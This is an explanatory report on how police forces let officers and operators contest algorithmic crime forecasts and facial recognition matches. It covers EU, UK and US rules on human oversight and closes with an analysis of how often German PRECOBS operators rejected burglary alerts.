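# How police departments let officers contest algorithmic recommendations, and whether it works

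## What officers are asked to accept, and what it means to contest it

Predictive policing uses statistical methods to estimate where and when crime is likely to occur, or who is likely to commit it or be a victim of it. American police forces have used such tools since at least the 1990s, according to a December 2024 US Department of Justice report on artificial intelligence in criminal justice. The early tools mapped clusters of past crime. Newer ones apply machine learning to larger collections of data, sometimes including weather and bus stop locations. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (2025), a study by Ferris and Lyall for the civil liberties group Statewatch, found that forces in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain also use or have used predictive policing tools.

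A recommendation here means any output of a police algorithm that a department expects an officer to consider, such as a square on a map, an alert, a risk level, or a facial recognition match. The term slightly overstates what existing predictive tools do. According to the Department of Justice, they estimate a general likelihood of crime and do not prescribe what police should do about it. An officer can therefore disagree with the estimate, with the response the department attaches to it, or with both. Ferris and Lyall write that the people these systems flag usually do not know about it and so cannot object. The officer is therefore often the only person in a position to object before police act.

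### From a police record to a decision

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will occur. After a burglary, for example, an officer records the type of crime, the address and a best guess at the time, and a model combines that record with thousands of others. One early tool, PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, because some property crimes have "aftershocks" in which the same group comes back or the place remains easy to break into. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), from the record of a 2024 workshop, describes how the software turned calls and crime reports into a map of high-risk squares, 500 feet on a side, and how departments advised officers to patrol those squares or park a car there. According to the think tank R Street, PredPol became the most widely used predictive policing software in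 the United States.

Officers and analysts can object at four points along this chain. An officer who learns that the burglary was really a quarrel between flatmates can correct the record before the model uses it. An analyst can screen the map before patrols receive it. The Department of Justice recommends this screening, and the German burglary software PRECOBS includes it as a formal step. A patrol officer can doubt that the square is at risk, or accept that it is but doubt that parking a car there will help. After the shift, the officer can report that the forecast was useless, hoping the complaint reaches whoever maintains the model.

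Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls the patrol officer's part of this the "handoff problem". In the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), she observes that what officers do with a prediction may vary by agency and by officer. In her example, an officer who has seen many forecasts for one part of town starts to concentrate on it, even on days when no forecast covers it. Disagreements are hard to count in such cases because the software has influenced the officer's decision without giving a recommendation the officer could reject.

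Person-based prediction forecasts who will offend or who will be harmed. The Los Angeles Police Department's Operation LASER, which ended in 2019, used a simple points formula. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork in the department, describes it in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A person received five points each for a violent crime on their record, documented gang affiliation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. That produced too long a list, so the department added a point for every police contact. Analysts wrote bulletins on the highest scorers, and officers had instructions to find, stop and interview these people, with broad discretion over how. Each stop added another point, so an officer who went along with a doubtful score raised it and made the next stop more likely.

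### False positives and false negatives

A forecast can predict harm that does not happen (a false positive) or safety when harm follows (a false negative). The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List produced many of both. John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND described it at the same National Academies workshop. It ranked people by their history of arrests alongside others and put 426 of them on a spreadsheet. Over the next year Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. The other 423 people on the list were false positives, and the 402 victims it missed were false negatives.

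Those figures, or at least the first, make the list look worse than it was. The list ranked people by relative risk and did not predict that each of them would die, and the tally leaves out people who were shot and survived. But an officer using the spreadsheet had to act on one name at a time, and for any one person the harm was unlikely.

It can be hard to tell whether a forecast about a place was wrong. R Street notes that in a 2023 analysis, roughly 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched reported crime. But some crime goes unreported, and a correct forecast looks wrong when a patrol deters the burglar. For this reason, the Department of Justice advises agencies to test a model on data from before its deployment as well as after. Crime counts in forecast areas can also be tiny. In a randomised experiment in Philadelphia, marked cars in these areas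 were associated with a 31% reduction in property crime, which the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies amounted to three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled grids. So nobody can judge an officer's decision to skip a forecast square by what happened there that evening.

### Challenges, overrides and refusals

Suppose a patrol officer is sent to a map square where the software forecasts burglary, but she knows that detectives arrested the likely burglar last night. If she tells her sergeant, she has made a challenge, which is any objection to a recommendation, whether or not it changes the decision. If the department then sends the car elsewhere and records that it departed from the forecast, that is an override. If she instead says nothing and drives somewhere more useful, that is an unrecorded refusal.

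The override rate is the share of recommendations that officers override, and the remainder is the acceptance rate. Both are inaccurate when officers refuse a recommendation without recording it, because a system that logs only overrides counts those refusals as acceptances. Some tools partly address this. PredPol, for example, could track how long officers spent in a target area, but a record of absence does not distinguish an officer who disagreed from one who had to answer an emergency call. Many refusals may go unrecorded. Snow interviewed public-sector staff about algorithmic tools for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgment, that ignoring it was the next most common response, and that deference was rare. These findings depend on what staff were willing to say about themselves, and the interviews did not measure how often anyone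 was right.

Some tools also permit overrides in only one direction. In VioGén, the Spanish system that scores the risk of further domestic abuse, an officer may raise the risk level but not lower it. In PRECOBS, by contrast, the operator may reject a burglary alert. Such rules usually exist because one kind of error does more harm than the other. If police underrate the danger to an abused woman, she may die, whereas overrating it takes up police time and puts unneeded restrictions on somebody. A needless burglary alert wastes patrol hours, so a department with few cars may want someone to reject weak alerts.

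Under a one-way rule, officers can raise a score but not lower it, so they can correct underestimates but not overestimates. Spreading protection over more cases may also leave less for each one. The rule changes what the statistics mean as well, because an officer who thinks a score is far too high but cannot lower it appears in the records as having accepted it.

### Three meanings of success

A challenge can succeed by changing the decision, by correcting an error, or by leading somebody to change the tool. People who quote figures on human oversight often confuse these kinds of success. Suppose officers receive 1,000 forecasts and override 100. The override rate is 10%, and all 100 overrides succeed in changing the decision. If later records show that the officers were right in 40 of those cases and the tool was right in the other 60, the overrides add 20 errors on balance. And if nobody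 sends the 40 good corrections to the people who maintain the model, it will keep making the same mistakes.

None of these figures can be worked out from another. A low override rate is equally consistent with an excellent tool and with officers who have stopped checking its recommendations. A challenge that doesn't change the decision at hand may still lead the department to fix the model, improving thousands of later decisions. The College of Policing's *Embed* (2025), guidance on deploying data-driven technologies from the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives forces a way to do this. It asks them to check for false positives and false negatives, and to use what they learn from monitoring to improve the tool.

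Proving that a changed decision was right is the hardest of the three. If an officer raises a risk score and police protect the victim, the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the officer prevented one or raised the score unnecessarily.

### Why departments want officers to disagree

The main practical argument for letting officers contest recommendations is that they have information the model lacks. A model works from recorded data, and much crime is never recorded. Victims in the United States reported 41.5% of violent crimes and 31.8% of property crimes to police in 2022, according to figures the Department of Justice cites. Records also become outdated. Chicago never updated its first list during the programme. Yet violence often grows out of something urgent, such as an escalating personal dispute, as Hollywood told the National Academies. An officer who knows both parties to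 such a dispute can have better evidence than a score based on old arrests. The Chicago case does not show how often officers have such knowledge or use it well.

The other argument concerns responsibility. In the United States, an officer who stops someone must have reasonable suspicion, based on the circumstances as a whole, that the person is involved in crime. According to the National Academies, Joh expects courts to accept predictions as one of those circumstances, so the law may restrain their use less than one might hope. The officer must still justify the stop. For facial recognition, the Department of Justice wants policies to treat a match as a lead that cannot establish probable cause without corroboration. British guidance is more administrative. In its *Introduction* (2025) to data-driven technologies, the College of Policing tells forces to record, where appropriate, which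 roles perform the "human-in-the-loop" function, meaning the human part in a decision that combines machine and human intelligence.

It would be unfair to hold officers responsible for a decision they had no power to change, but giving them that power does not guarantee that they feel responsible. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support in organisations, draws on earlier psychological research to explain how mental shortcuts lead people to shift responsibility for outcomes onto automated systems. A department can then hold an officer formally accountable for a decision that, in practice, nobody made.

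### Two ways to miss an error

Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Confirmation bias is trusting a recommendation because it matches what one already believed. Selten's thesis on street-level police work, *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms* (2021), describes automation bias as trusting algorithmic advice too much and confirmation bias as trusting it selectively. Officers with automation bias give their own knowledge too little weight, while those with confirmation bias give their own opinions too much.

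*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. An override button helps somewhat with errors of commission but does very little about errors of omission. An officer who overlooks a threat to someone because that person is not on the list has no recommendation to override.

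Officers may be least alert to mistakes in the systems that make the fewest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of US military cadets, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. That finding may not carry over neatly to policing. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no automation bias in any of three experiments on public-sector decisions. In one, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants, conducted soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, did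 not reproduce that pattern.

Selective trust may be the bigger problem for police. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report from an experiment that street-level officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. Officers are therefore least likely to catch a tool's mistake about a neighbourhood when they already share it. Asking officers to commit to a forecast before seeing the tool's could protect against automation bias, but it could also harden a wrong opinion. Durham Constabulary's custody tool, HART, offers some evidence on how officers' forecasts compare with an algorithm's.

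### The worry about discretion

Departments bought these tools partly because they distrusted unaided judgment. Ratcliffe reminded the National Academies that before the software, a sergeant sent extra officers to areas thought to be crime-prone, a method with its own biases and no transparency. Every override brings back some of that bias and lack of transparency. Two officers who see the same score may treat two similar people differently, and neither the people nor the department may find out why.

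Officers' predictions are not obviously better than an algorithm's. Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi of the Philadelphia Police Department asked officers on a gun violence task force, and a group of police analysts, to name the highest-risk people in their districts. Their algorithm significantly outperformed both groups, according to the National Academies. This is evidence against replacing the tool with intuition, but weaker evidence against letting officers override it. An officer who overrides has seen the recommendation and departs from it in a particular case, perhaps for a reason no model could take into account.

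Research on overrides is discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews earlier studies, which suggest that people typically misjudge when and how to diverge from an algorithm and show racial bias in how they use its advice. Judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks and courtrooms, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of police officers on patrol.

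The algorithm is not a neutral standard for judging officers' decisions, either. Rashida Richardson, a law professor at Northeastern University, argued at the National Academies workshop that racial segregation and uneven policing shape the crime data that place-based tools depend on. If she is right, an officer who rejects a forecast may be correcting an existing bias or introducing a new one, and both count equally toward the override rate.

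## Laws and force policies that give officers authority to disagree

Police officers work under orders, so an officer who doubts a forecast needs to know whether the law or force policy allows them to act on that doubt. The most detailed legal text on the question is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police tools. Britain and the United States have no equivalent statute, so officers there rely on data protection law, professional guidance and local policy.

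### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that builds a system, and the deployer, here the police force. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

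The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duty for the police. Under Article 26(2), a force must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the important addition, because a force that bought software with an override button but ordered its officers never to use it would struggle to show that it had complied.

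Neither article gives every officer a right to override algorithmic recommendations. The powers belong to the people the force chooses as overseers, and Article 26(3) leaves the force free to organise its own staff. A force could therefore give the powers to one analyst at headquarters and not to any patrol officers.

The powers in Article 14 also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". This could matter a good deal for Spain's VioGén system, where an officer may raise a domestic abuse score but not lower it. Read literally, a power to reverse an output should let officers change the score in either direction, but the wording also allows Spain to argue that it is not appropriate to let one officer reduce an abused woman's protection.

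Under the EU AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a facial recognition match, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police work if they consider the check disproportionate. A narrower rule in Article 26 bars police who run facial recognition on recorded footage from making a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based solely on the system's output.

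Article 26 also requires forces to monitor their systems and to suspend any that they have reason to think present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep each system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum would be far too short for some police tools, such as one that forecasts reoffending over two years, because a force could delete the logs before anyone could check the forecast against them.

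*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers' duties does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can use its manual to warn officers about over-reliance, but it has little control over a custody suite where a sergeant has a queue of suspects and a shift about to end.

### When these duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to police forces. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed the duties for police tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

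The duties apply to a system already in use on the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so officers who use older tools may wait longer. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The same law weakened a training duty that was already in force. Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate". It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, which is a much easier duty to meet. The bans kept their original date, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the first ones, including the ban on certain crime forecasts, have applied since 2 February 2025.

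### Which forecasts the Act covers, and which it bans

An officer can benefit from Article 14 only if the tool counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) include in this category, for example, software that estimates the danger to a domestic abuse victim and software that scores how likely a detained young suspect is to reoffend. They exclude software that forecasts burglaries by area and time, provided that the forecast is not linked to identifiable people.

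That leaves out much of predictive policing. If the final guidelines keep this position, Article 14 will not give any power to override to an officer whom PredPol sends to a map square, or to an operator looking at a PRECOBS alert. Any such power must come from the force or the software's design. The Act's recitals also exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple points formula like the one in Operation LASER would probably fall outside Article 14 too.

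A force must still meet the high-risk duties even if an officer makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission has confirmed that a high-risk tool stays high-risk when a person is involved in the decision.

Human involvement matters more under Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, gives two police examples. The first, which the Commission presumes is illegal, is a system that predicts terrorism from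 people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The second, which it considers likely to be illegal, rates children as future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score.

The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of their conversations about buying weapons on the dark web. Software then combines forecasts about places with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. The word "already" and this example suggest that officers need grounds for suspicion before they consult the software, so they cannot make a banned forecast lawful by reviewing it afterwards and agreeing with it.

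Another of the Commission's examples makes this less clear. It allows police to use software that flags apparently dangerous behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person meaningfully assesses the alert before police act. In this case the officer's assessment comes after the software's, and its quality helps determine whether the tool is lawful. A force therefore has a reason to describe a weak review as meaningful.

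The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, companies or administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. But if software uses a neighbourhood's crime score to profile a resident, the Commission treats the result as a forecast about a person. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, says in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban's threshold is high because all its conditions must be met at once. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, the think tank wrote that no regulator had announced any enforcement of them.

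### What makes human involvement "meaningful"

Many laws restrict decisions taken "solely" by automated means. A department can meet the literal terms of such a law by having someone approve every output without reading it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

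None of the seven defined the word precisely, but Green found three conditions that recur in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to depart from the recommendation, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. A custody sergeant who may overrule a score but sees nothing else meets only part of this test, as does one who has the whole case file but doesn't know what the score measures.

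Regulators have been clearer about what makes human oversight inadequate. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, took the view that the rules on automated decisions still apply when a person merely rubber-stamps the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice came closer to describing the reviewer's job in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that checks air passengers' records for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The Court required a person to review every positive match individually. The European Commission, which regards the judgment as a possible guide to human assessment under Article 5, summarizes it as requiring reviewers to use objective criteria to find false positives and prevent discrimination. This is much more useful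 to an officer than the word "meaningful" because it identifies the errors to look for. But the review covers only people the software has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous passenger the software missed.

### British law and guidance

In Britain, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how police use personal data for law enforcement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Part 3's rules on automated decisions. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

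The 2025 Act lets police automate more decisions. The earlier rules prohibited solely automated decisions with serious consequences unless the law required or authorised them. The Act largely confines that restriction to decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or biometrics. For other decisions, the force must tell the person affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. It may withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

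All of these rights belong to the person affected by the decision. Officers benefit only indirectly, because a force that doesn't want the rules on automated decisions to apply must give someone real influence over the outcome, usually an officer or a member of police staff.

In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of UK forces, endorsed a Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing. Its principles include transparency, explainability and accountability. The covenant is a public commitment about how forces will behave, but it gives officers no enforceable legal rights.

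The College of Policing's guidance is more practical. It tells forces to record, where appropriate, which roles act as the human in the loop, which at least gives an officer in such a role something to cite. Forces are supposed to take account of the College's national guidance but may depart from it for a good reason. A record of who holds the role also does not establish how far that person may go in rejecting a recommendation.

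### ALGO-CARE and the Durham custody tool

In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) proposed ALGO-CARE, a checklist for forces considering an algorithm. They developed it around HART, Durham Constabulary's tool for forecasting whether an arrested person will reoffend. Custody officers used HART to help decide who could join a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. One of the researchers worked for the force, which gave the team inside knowledge of the tool.

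The name is an acronym of eight headings, each with a set of questions. Only one heading directly protects an officer's freedom to disagree.

| Heading | What a force should ask | Bearing on an officer who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Is the output only advice, and does an officer keep discretion over the decision? | Protects disagreement directly |
| Lawful | Does the tool serve a policing purpose, and is the intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate? | Little, unless the officer objects to the tool as a whole |
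| Granularity | Are the categories detailed enough, and are the data sound and recent? | Supplies grounds for an objection |
| Ownership | Does the force need rights to inspect and change the code? | Affects whether an objection can lead to a repair |
| Challengeable | How will the force audit the tool and notify the people it affects? | Provides audits, but no route for officers' objections |
| Accuracy | How often is the tool wrong, in which direction, and is that acceptable? | Shows officers which errors to expect |
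| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent and in the public interest? | Little in an individual case |
| Explainable | Is there information on how much each factor affects the score? | Helps an officer give a reason |

The "Advisory" questions have a practical justification, because HART used only Durham's own records and had no access to data from other forces, other local agencies or the national police computer systems. Custody officers had local knowledge and could consult some of those other systems, so Oswald and colleagues expected them often to have information that should override the forecast. The questions also fit a principle of British public law that officials with discretion may not give it up by applying a rule mechanically.

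The questions under the heading "Challengeable" concern audits for bias and notice to individuals. An officer who thinks that HART repeatedly misjudges one kind of suspect will not learn from these questions whom to tell.

It is hard to make a complicated model "explainable". HART contains more than 4.2 million decision points, each dependent on the ones before it. The authors concede that even if the force published them all, a reader would need a huge amount of time to understand them. A custody officer could still learn which factors generally matter most, but would find it very hard to trace why one suspect received a particular forecast. Durham did have officers record their own forecast whenever they used the tool, which gave them another way to register a different view.

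The authors do not think discretion solves every problem. They argue that forces should not use algorithms at all for some decisions, such as those that may affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

### Federal advice and local rules in the United States

American federal rules on AI mostly bind federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told those agencies to provide human oversight and operator training for "high-impact" AI. It covers the FBI, for example, but a city police department does not have to follow it. The recommendations in the Department of Justice's December 2024 report also lack the force of law for local police.

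A local officer's authority to disagree comes from constitutional limits on stops and arrests, state law, city ordinances and the department's manual. Washington State has one of the clearer statutes. Green reports that a 2020 law there lets state and local agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances, but only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". The reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. The law covers only facial recognition, so it doesn't help an officer who disagrees with a map of predicted burglaries or a list of high-risk people.

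In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Green describes the case as the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty match, and writes that the match was clearly wrong. Under a 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone. They also may not rely solely on a photo line-up held directly after the search, because a witness may pick the lookalike the software found. Under the New York Police Department's policy, a possible match is similarly a lead that does not by itself justify an arrest.

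These policies forbid officers to follow the software without other evidence, whereas Article 14 lets them go against it. A prohibition may work better for nervous or junior officers, because an officer who refuses to make an arrest on a match alone is obeying the department's rule and doesn't have to claim to know better than the software. But the prohibition only guards against wrong matches, so it doesn't help an officer who thinks the software has missed the right person.

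### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks most oversight rules wrongly assume that people can recognise an algorithm's errors. As evidence against this assumption, he cites courtroom research and a study of live facial recognition in London. Officers in the London study were not obliged to believe the software, but they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

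He also argues, more seriously, that the rules make bad tools easier to adopt. The company behind COMPAS, an American tool that forecasts reoffending, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and advised staff to override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that judges would exercise discretion. In both cases, the freedom of staff or judges to disagree became a reason to tolerate a tool with known faults. When such a tool does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who had the final say. An officer may therefore be responsible for catching errors without having the information or time to do so.

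Green would make the institution, rather than the individual, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

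A recent Dutch case supports him. The probation service used OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that the tool had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry then told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it. An override corrects only one score, so somebody must have the power to change or withdraw the tool when faults occur on that scale.

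The best reply is that approval in advance cannot catch a mistake in a particular case. Even an excellent burglary model approved by a city council will send a car to the wrong street if an officer recorded a quarrel between flatmates as a break-in. Somebody on the spot has to be able to say that the recommendation is wrong, and people can sometimes spot such errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

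Green wants proof that oversight works before an agency adopts a tool, but a force may not be able to learn how its officers will treat a tool until they use it. Oswald and colleagues suggest allowing unproven algorithms only in a controlled and time-limited way. Such a trial could produce the evidence Green asks for, although the people whom police score during the trial bear the risk.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Green does not want to abolish human oversight, only to stop its use as an excuse for buying a model. An officer's power to override a model can be useful when it is occasionally badly wrong, but that is a poor reason to buy it. Green's proposal is harder to assess than his criticism because it rests mainly on the failures of the current approach rather than on results from agencies that have tried the alternative.

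### What the rules leave open

Articles 14 and 26 do not protect officers from discipline for overriding a score in good faith, and neither does ALGO-CARE. A custody officer who follows a score can cite it if the decision is later questioned, but one who rejects a score and releases a man who then attacks someone has only their own judgment to cite. A cautious officer may therefore accept a doubtful "high risk" score even when the rules plainly permit disagreement.

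The texts also do not guarantee officers time to think. The "necessary support" in Article 26(2) could include enough time to read a case file, but the article sets no minimum, and a force could argue that a training course and a telephone helpline are enough. The time officers need varies greatly between tools. An officer reviewing a domestic abuse score may be able to call the victim or a colleague, while one who receives a live facial recognition alert may have only seconds before the person disappears into a crowd.

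An officer who objects also has no right to a reasoned answer. Article 26 requires a force to monitor a high-risk system and, where relevant, to inform the provider of its findings. A pattern of complaints from officers could prompt such a report, but neither the force nor the provider has to tell the officers whether they were right or why nothing changed. A force could choose to reply or pass the complaint to an ethics committee. If it does neither, an officer has little reason to write down the next objection and may ignore the forecast instead.

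## Operators who can reject a burglary forecast before patrols see it

PRECOBS is a German program that forecasts burglaries. Its alerts reach patrols only after a police officer, called the operator, accepts them. An operator who doubts an alert can therefore stop it without persuading anyone, whereas an officer who has to file an objection may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

Researchers have also counted how often operators rejected forecasts. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner, 2017) evaluated the first six months, from 30 October 2015 to 30 April 2016, of a planned one-year police pilot in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. Baden-Württemberg's state criminal police office commissioned the evaluation from a Max Planck Institute, which had no part in planning or running the pilot.

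### How one burglary sets off an alert

Burglars often strike again within days, close to a recent break-in. Criminologists call the later crime a near repeat. The studies Gerstner cites set the time limit at between seven days and a month, and the distance limit usually at between 100 and 400 metres. But many burglaries are not followed by a near repeat, so a program that sent patrols out after every burglary would waste much of their time.

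PRECOBS applies two tests. It first compares the police record of the crime with a catalogue of "triggers", details that suggest a near repeat, and "anti-triggers", details that suggest there won't be one. These include the type and position of the building, what the burglar took and how the burglar worked. It then checks whether the burglary happened in an area where near repeats had been common. Before the pilot, the software's developer searched old records for such areas and simulated how well forecasts would have worked there. Only a burglary inside one of these areas can set off an alert automatically.

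In Baden-Württemberg, PRECOBS received new burglary records three times a day. When a burglary passed both tests, it generated an alert for the area within 500 metres of the scene. Police were supposed to patrol this area more heavily until about seven days after the burglary.

PRECOBS applies if-then rules and does not learn new ones. Gerstner writes that police officers would make similar forecasts from experience, only more slowly. An operator can therefore check an alert by thinking through the case, which custody sergeants could not do with Durham's HART.

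### The operator's choices

The operator can accept or reject an automatic alert. PRECOBS also produces "early alerts" when a burglary meets some of the criteria but the police record is still incomplete. The operator can accept or reject these too, or wait for the next batch of data to complete the record. When the operator accepts an alert, the software creates a short document with a map, which goes to the local police stations.

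Operators can also issue their own forecasts. Each near-repeat area has a 500-metre-wide fringe around it, where the software shows burglaries but leaves operators to create an alert for any that they think looks like the start of a series. Operators could also create alerts outside the fringe, but did so only four times in the six months.

Operators who can make their own forecasts, as well as veto the software's, can respond to threats that the software misses. The Stuttgart operators told Gerstner that before PRECOBS they tended to wait for a series of burglaries to develop before acting, and that their own forecasts now let them react sooner.

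Checking the alerts took little time. Half of the accepted alerts went out within two hours of the data reaching PRECOBS, and three-quarters within about seven hours. Most of the delay occurred before the data arrived, because victims were away from home or officers had not yet recorded the crime. The median time from burglary to alert was 20 hours. When another offence followed, the median gap between the two crimes was 56 hours, which usually left time for an operator to check the alert. But a quarter of these first follow-up offences came within about 17 hours, often too soon for any alert to help.

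### How often operators rejected alerts

PRECOBS and its operators produced 206 alerts during the six months. The operators accepted 183 and rejected 23, or 11%. The rejection rate was 7% in Stuttgart (8 of 119) and 17% in Karlsruhe (15 of 87).

The overall figure understates how often operators disagreed with the software, because 93 of the 206 alerts were forecasts the operators made themselves. Gerstner's tables list how many alerts of each type existed and how many went out, and the difference is the number rejected.

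| Type of alert | Total | Accepted | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert | 74 | 64 | 10 | 14% |
| Early alert | 39 | 30 | 9 | 23% |
| Both machine-generated types | 113 | 94 | 19 | 17% |
| Operator's own forecast | 93 | 89 | 4 | 4% |
| All alerts | 206 | 183 | 23 | 11% |

Operators therefore overrode 17% of the software's own recommendations. The other four rejected forecasts came from operators, so rejecting them did not mean disagreeing with the software. An operator may have had second thoughts, or a colleague may have advised against the alert.

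Counting only machine-generated alerts also narrows the gap between the two cities, because 74 of Stuttgart's 119 alerts were the operators' own. Operators rejected 5 of the remaining 45 in Stuttgart (11%) and 14 of 68 machine-generated alerts in Karlsruhe (21%). Karlsruhe's rate is still almost twice as high, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Operators also rejected a higher share of early alerts than of automatic ones, perhaps because early alerts rest on incomplete records, but 9 rejections against 10 is thin evidence of a difference.

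Operators sent out 89 of their own forecasts and stopped 19 of the software's, so the rejection rate alone leaves out most of what they contributed. The 89 can't all be counted as corrections of the software, though, because PRECOBS is designed to leave the fringe to the operator.

### Whether the rejections were right

Every rejection changed the decision, since no patrol received the alert. It is much harder to tell whether the operators were right, but PRECOBS recorded later offences for both rejected and accepted alerts, so the two can be compared. At least one follow-up offence came after 7 of the 23 rejected alerts (30%) and 77 of the 183 accepted ones (42%).

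The difference favours the operators, but it is small. If they had rejected 23 alerts at random, one would expect about nine to have had a follow-up offence, so they did better than chance by roughly two alerts. Three more follow-up offences among the rejected alerts would have erased the difference. By a standard statistical calculation, the true follow-up rate for the kind of alert operators rejected could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%.

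The result also depends on what counts as a follow-up offence. PRECOBS defined it broadly, as a later crime in the circle, the near-repeat area or its fringe, within about seven days and with fitting features. Gerstner also applied a stricter definition, which counted only near repeats within seven days and 600 metres of the first burglary. These followed 5 of the 23 rejected alerts (22%) and 46 of the 183 accepted ones (25%). If the 23 alerts had been rejected at random, about six would have been followed by a near repeat, so by this definition the operators did barely better than chance.

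Extra patrols also distort the comparison. Using location data from police vehicles, Gerstner found that police presence rose during 94% of accepted alerts, with a median increase of about 49%. If these patrols deterred some burglars, more offences would have followed the accepted alerts without the extra patrols, and the comparison underestimates how well the operators judged.

The accepted and rejected alerts also differ in origin. Almost half of the accepted ones were operator forecasts, while most of the rejected ones came from the software. The fairest comparison would be between software alerts that operators accepted and those they rejected, but Gerstner breaks down follow-up offences by city, not by type of alert.

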